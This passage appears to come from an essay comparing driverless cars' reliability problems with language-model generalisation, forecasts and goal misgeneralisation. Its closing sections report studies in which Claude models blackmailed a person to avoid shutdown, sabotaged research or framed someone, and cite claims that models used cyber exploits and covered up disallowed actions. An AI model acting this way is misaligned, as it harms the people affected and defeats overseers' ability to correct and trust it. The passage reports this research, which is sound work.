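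The explanation also doesn't account for differences between tasks that are both easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A computer can test software about as easily as it can check a proof. The difference more likely comes from what each company chose to train on.

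Even in physics, checking is less reliable than the near-perfect scores suggest. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, points out that a number matching the reference answer doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that expert regrading revealed broken evaluations in leading benchmarks.

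How well a language model does a task also still depends on how close the task is to its training text. Language models wrote fluent letters and summaries years before they could prove theorems, although no program can reliably check whether a letter is well written. Their original training data included a vast number of letters. A model may therefore become good at a task either because its training data contain many examples or because it can practise against a reliable checker. Research plans are plentiful in text, but good ones are scarcer and harder to tell from bad ones, so neither method works well for them.

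The distinction may also partly explain where self-driving cars fail. A simulator can easily detect a collision, and Waymo's cars are very good at avoiding collisions. It is harder to write a general rule for whether a car was right to wait for an officer who had gone out of view, or to leave a lane because of an odd arrangement of cones. But this can't be the whole reason, because a simulator that placed the cones also has a record of which lane is closed.

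Household chores would be a useful test of the explanation that checking matters most. If it is right, a few months of practice in simulated kitchens and laundry rooms should raise scores quickly, including in rooms and on machines that the developers kept out of training. If scores rise only on the machines used for practice, the training domain will have grown without much gain in generalisation.

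## Arguments that reason from cars to language models

Driverless cars were on public roads years before most people had used a language model, so commentators often treat the cars' history as a preview. Some argue that language models will fail as the cars did because both work the same way. Others argue that language models will take about as long to become reliable. The comparison also raises the question of whether a system whose skills carry over to a new situation will also keep the aims its developers intended.

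### The argument from a shared mechanism

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, makes the first argument in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model guesses the next word from patterns in its training data, and a driving network guesses what an object is or how to steer in much the same way.
2. Systems that guess like this struggle when the world does not match their training data, and it is hard to predict where they will fail.
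3. Driverless cars have already shown this on the road.
4. Language models will therefore fail in similar ways, and regulators should set limits on their use.

Her evidence for the third premise includes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. She also describes a Cruise robotaxi that began a left turn in June 2022, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it. A third example, the Cruise car that ran into an articulated bus in San Francisco, fits her explanation less well. She uses it to warn that a model can go out of date, such as when a fleet moves to a city with different buses, but articulated buses were already common in San Francisco at the time of the crash.

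The first premise is true, but it is also true of trained networks that work well, so we can't infer from it how far a system can go from its training data before it fails. Waymo's cars also rely on statistical guesses, and their injury rate in Atlanta was close to their rate elsewhere.

Cummings also wrote that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information" and cannot learn about something new until it appears often enough in their training data. That is no longer true of the best models, which can figure out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

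Her point about unpredictability has held up better. Shortening the instructions roughly halved Claude's accuracy on an eye chart, which few people would have predicted. A system can cope with many new situations and still fail at some that look easy.

### Marcus on outliers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more specific version of the argument, which grew out of experiments he published in 1998. In one, which he describes to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he trained small neural networks to copy a number, using only even numbers written in binary, such as 0110 for 6. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones.

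Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last digit was 0 in every training example. Standard training changes a connection's weight in proportion to the signal coming into it. If a 0 sends no signal, the weights from the last input digit never change. The network also learns to output 0 as the last digit, whatever the other digits are. Given 0111, which is 7, it will tend to answer 0110.

The training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". People choose the first rule because they have copied many other things. A current language model can copy an odd number too, presumably because its training text contains every kind of copying. The experiment tested a network after very narrow training, much like later experiments in which models trained on four-letter strings failed on five-letter strings. It doesn't show what happens after broad training.

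In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus argues that neural networks are still bad at outliers, meaning cases far from their training examples, and that this explains the failures of both driverless cars and language models. He quotes Phil Koopman on a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman said the software could not identify the trailer because it had not been trained on pictures of an overturned one and the lights were in unusual positions. A person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus concludes that a car needs a general rule against running into big things, regardless of their orientation.

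That is a good rule, but a car can follow it only if its software detects that something big is there, and according to Koopman, the software failed to do this. Lidar can help because it can detect a solid object without classifying it. A car that brakes whenever it might be facing something big will also brake for shadows, which is the problem behind the complaints about Teslas. Rules written by programmers can be brittle too, like the ones that kept Uber's car from braking in time in Tempe.

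Marcus's predictions about self-driving cars have a mixed record. In a 2016 interview, which he quotes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (2023), he said that the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but might not adapt to another city's style of driving. Waymo's results in five metropolitan areas suggest that they can, at least after the company has prepared them for each city. He also wrote that the cars would always encounter something new, however much data they trained on, and the flood and the closed freeway lanes support that claim.

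His claims about language models have proved less accurate. He told Hoffmann that generative AI does not work for the formal reasoning that chess requires, but the best model now plays at the level of a strong club player. He was closer to the truth when he said more data alone would not solve the problem. Larger models made little progress on the first ARC puzzles until OpenAI added reinforcement learning.

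Marcus also recommends combining neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. Models that write programs and computer-checked proofs arguably do this already, so some of their recent success supports his advice. But neural networks write those programs and proofs, so the same success may also weaken his earlier argument that such networks lack a good way to form sufficiently general abstractions.

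Marcus's main claim is hard to test because "outlier" has no fixed meaning. If every task a model fails counts as an outlier, and every task it masters counts as close to its training data, no result could refute him. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test because its designers chose the games for their novelty before anyone knew which models would succeed. The March 2026 scores supported Marcus, but the autumn scores count against him unless developers had trained their models on close imitations of the games.

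### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, bases his argument on how long self-driving cars have taken to develop. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. A product whose failures can do serious harm needs several nines, so a good demonstration is weak evidence that it is nearly ready. Karpathy applies this argument to software that language models write for real use, where a mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

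| Success rate | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Gain over the previous row, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | – |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.9 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 0.009 |

If each nine of reliability takes the same work, a team whose demonstration works 90% of the time has done a fifth of the work needed for 99.999%. Each additional nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, but a casual user will notice less and less improvement. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years.

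Karpathy offers no data to show that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and later nines may take more because failures become rarer. To collect 1,000 examples of failure, a team needs 10,000 attempts at 90% reliability but 10 million at 99.99%. Larger fleets and better simulators may offset this, but not necessarily by exactly the amount needed to keep the work constant.

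The number of nines also depends on what counts as an attempt. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so 99.99993% of their miles pass without one. That is six nines, compared with five for the human benchmark. If an attempt is a stretch of 100,000 miles, only about 93.5% pass without an injury crash, which is one nine. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the cars achieve even one nine at closed freeway lanes.

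Most of the evidence on language models so far concerns progress toward 90% reliability. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose suddenly rather than steadily, but Karpathy's rule applies only once a system already works 90% of the time. On Epoch AI's own office tasks, the best models still met well under 90% of the requirements.

### Forecasts from a demonstration

In about 2014, Karpathy had a perfect ride in one of the cars that became Waymo's, and he thought the technology was very close. One perfect ride is hardly any evidence of reliability, since even ten in a row would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure on one ride in four. According to Karpathy, a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads as early as 1986. Forty years later, Waymo runs a large commercial service but cannot use California's freeways.

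Sceptics have misjudged the timing too. In August 2023, after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco, a technology optimist wrote on X that self-driving cars had arrived "slightly late". Marcus replied that no truly self-driving car existed yet, because people were always watching, in the car or remotely. The optimist was wrong about Cruise, which lost its driverless permits that October. But Waymo went on to drive more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Marcus had underestimated how useful a car with remote help could be.

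The best-known forecasts for AI in late 2026 are much more aggressive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

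Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

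These forecasts have moved earlier, whereas in Karpathy's experience with cars the expected finish kept moving later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November dates are earlier still. The group has also been too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

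The history of cars would be a stronger objection to these forecasts if AI research had to be as reliable as driving, but the forecasters do not think it does. To forecast automated coding, Kokotajlo used the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In April he lowered the length he required from tasks that would take a person three years to tasks that would take one year. An 80% success rate is below even one nine (90%), but it may be enough for experiments, since researchers can discard the failures. However, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does.

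### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a car that has driven into deep water, a language model can often try again, which greatly changes Karpathy's arithmetic. If a model succeeds on 90% of independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out the successes, five attempts raise the success rate to 99.999% (1 − 0.1⁵). The four extra nines, each of which would otherwise have taken a long time to achieve, then require only some extra computing.

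However, retrying works only if the failures are independent. If a model fails on the same 1% of tasks every time, more attempts can't raise its success rate above 99%. Outliers are likely to cause repeated failures like these, because the model has the same gaps in its training data on every attempt. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup minutes apart for much the same reason. Retrying also requires a reliable way to check the results, which research plans and many other kinds of office work lack.

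Patel also raised with Karpathy the common argument that self-driving took so long because driving errors do so much harm, whereas a bad line of code usually does little. Karpathy replied that the harm from a software failure is almost unbounded. Agents also write code so quickly that they would have frequent accidents even at a human driver's error rate, which Patel put at one mistake every seven years. Since then, agents have acted more widely in the world. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

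Patel's most interesting objection was that much of the time spent on self-driving went into perception and common sense, which language models now get from their general training with almost no extra effort. Moving them to a new kind of work would then be like moving a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. His example was somebody waving to direct a car, which he thought a modern system would understand without special training. Thirteen months later Waymo issued its recall over police hand signals, although its driving system included a vision-language model. The fault may have been in another part of the software, so the recall does not refute Patel, but Karpathy's doubt about how much general training provides still looks reasonable.

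Karpathy conceded more about the differences in cost and speed. Copying software is far cheaper than building cars, and a model doing office work can be larger and slower than one that steers a car. He added that remote staff, insurance, law and public hostility had shaped the cars' progress, and that AI would face equivalents of the people who put traffic cones on robotaxis.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. As an example of people protecting the status quo, they cite resistance to driverless cars "despite their being safer than humans". On this view, the history of driverless cars mainly shows what happens after a technology works.

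The evidence only partly supports that. Waymo's safety advantage is well established for injuries on city streets, but not for freeways. California's freeway ban was a response to a technical failure. Social limits often depend on technical ones, so the two are hard to separate.

Kapoor and colleagues, who published their essay on the same day as the November forecasts, also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced. Their disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is therefore partly about how much of AI research resembles tasks that are easy to verify.

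### Whether good conduct carries over as skill does

Cummings, Marcus and Karpathy mostly discuss failures of competence. A system can also stay competent outside its training conditions but pursue the wrong goal, and so earn little of the intended reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this *goal misgeneralisation* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right. As with Marcus's even numbers, the training data did not determine which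 rule to learn.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The right choice depends on what the designer meant, which the agent could not learn by getting better at mazes.

Greater skill may even make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is valuable. If its model of value is biased, improving its model of the world helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. After training ends, a wrong goal is also less likely to be corrected than a false belief about the world. The agent may notice a false belief when its plan fails, but all its plans can succeed while it pursues the wrong goal.

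More varied training helps if it includes situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a substitute lead to different results. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. If such levels are much rarer, ordinary training may do little to correct the agent. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, an agent that always goes right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward.

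*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that gives such levels more influence. It trains an agent to minimise its largest *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets in a level and the best it could have got. Training therefore concentrates on the levels where going right fails badly, however rare they are. In tests on simple grid worlds, this kind of training was more robust than randomly varying the levels, though it did not always find the ideal policy. It also needs a simulator that can produce levels where going right fails, and Waymo faces the same difficulty with situations nobody foresaw.

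The closest evidence for language models comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies fictional dilemmas where older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In one, a model had access to emails showing that it was about to be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair. Nearly all of the models' training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, without tools to act with. The researchers think this gap in training largely caused the misbehaviour, and that in unfamiliar settings the models reverted to behaving like AI characters in stories.

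Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. But models trained this way did not do better on separate audits of their behaviour, so the training had probably improved the test results more than it had corrected the underlying problem.

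Training carried over much further when the examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the model giving advice. This reduced misbehaviour in the original test as much as the largest set of direct examples had, with 28 times less data, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. In one experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

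*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models later trained on the same examples of good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Such examples therefore do not fully determine a model's values, much as CoinRun's levels did not determine the agent's goal.

Other repairs have also worked outside the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now produce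 much of a model's skill. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used tasks chosen to encourage harmless behaviour.

In December 2026, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging view, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that good conduct can carry over to very different situations if the training is right, but it suggests that developers can't yet rely on this happening. Meanwhile, the models' skills have spread to unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems within months.

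The priority failures in Waymo's cars look similar from outside. A car that recognised a stopped school bus and then drove smoothly past it was driving competently but toward the wrong aim. Before the August 2025 release, keeping out of the way had presumably seldom conflicted with obeying the bus's signals. In both fields, repairs for known cases have also failed to cover other cases, as Waymo's June update for freeway closures apparently did.

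But goal misgeneralisation concerns learned goals, and it is unclear from Waymo's reports whether its cars learned the ranking that failed. Engineers could find and change a ranking that programmers wrote. If the cars learned it from data, engineers could not look it up, so Waymo would have to test the repaired software on many unfamiliar conflicts between aims to find out what it had learned.
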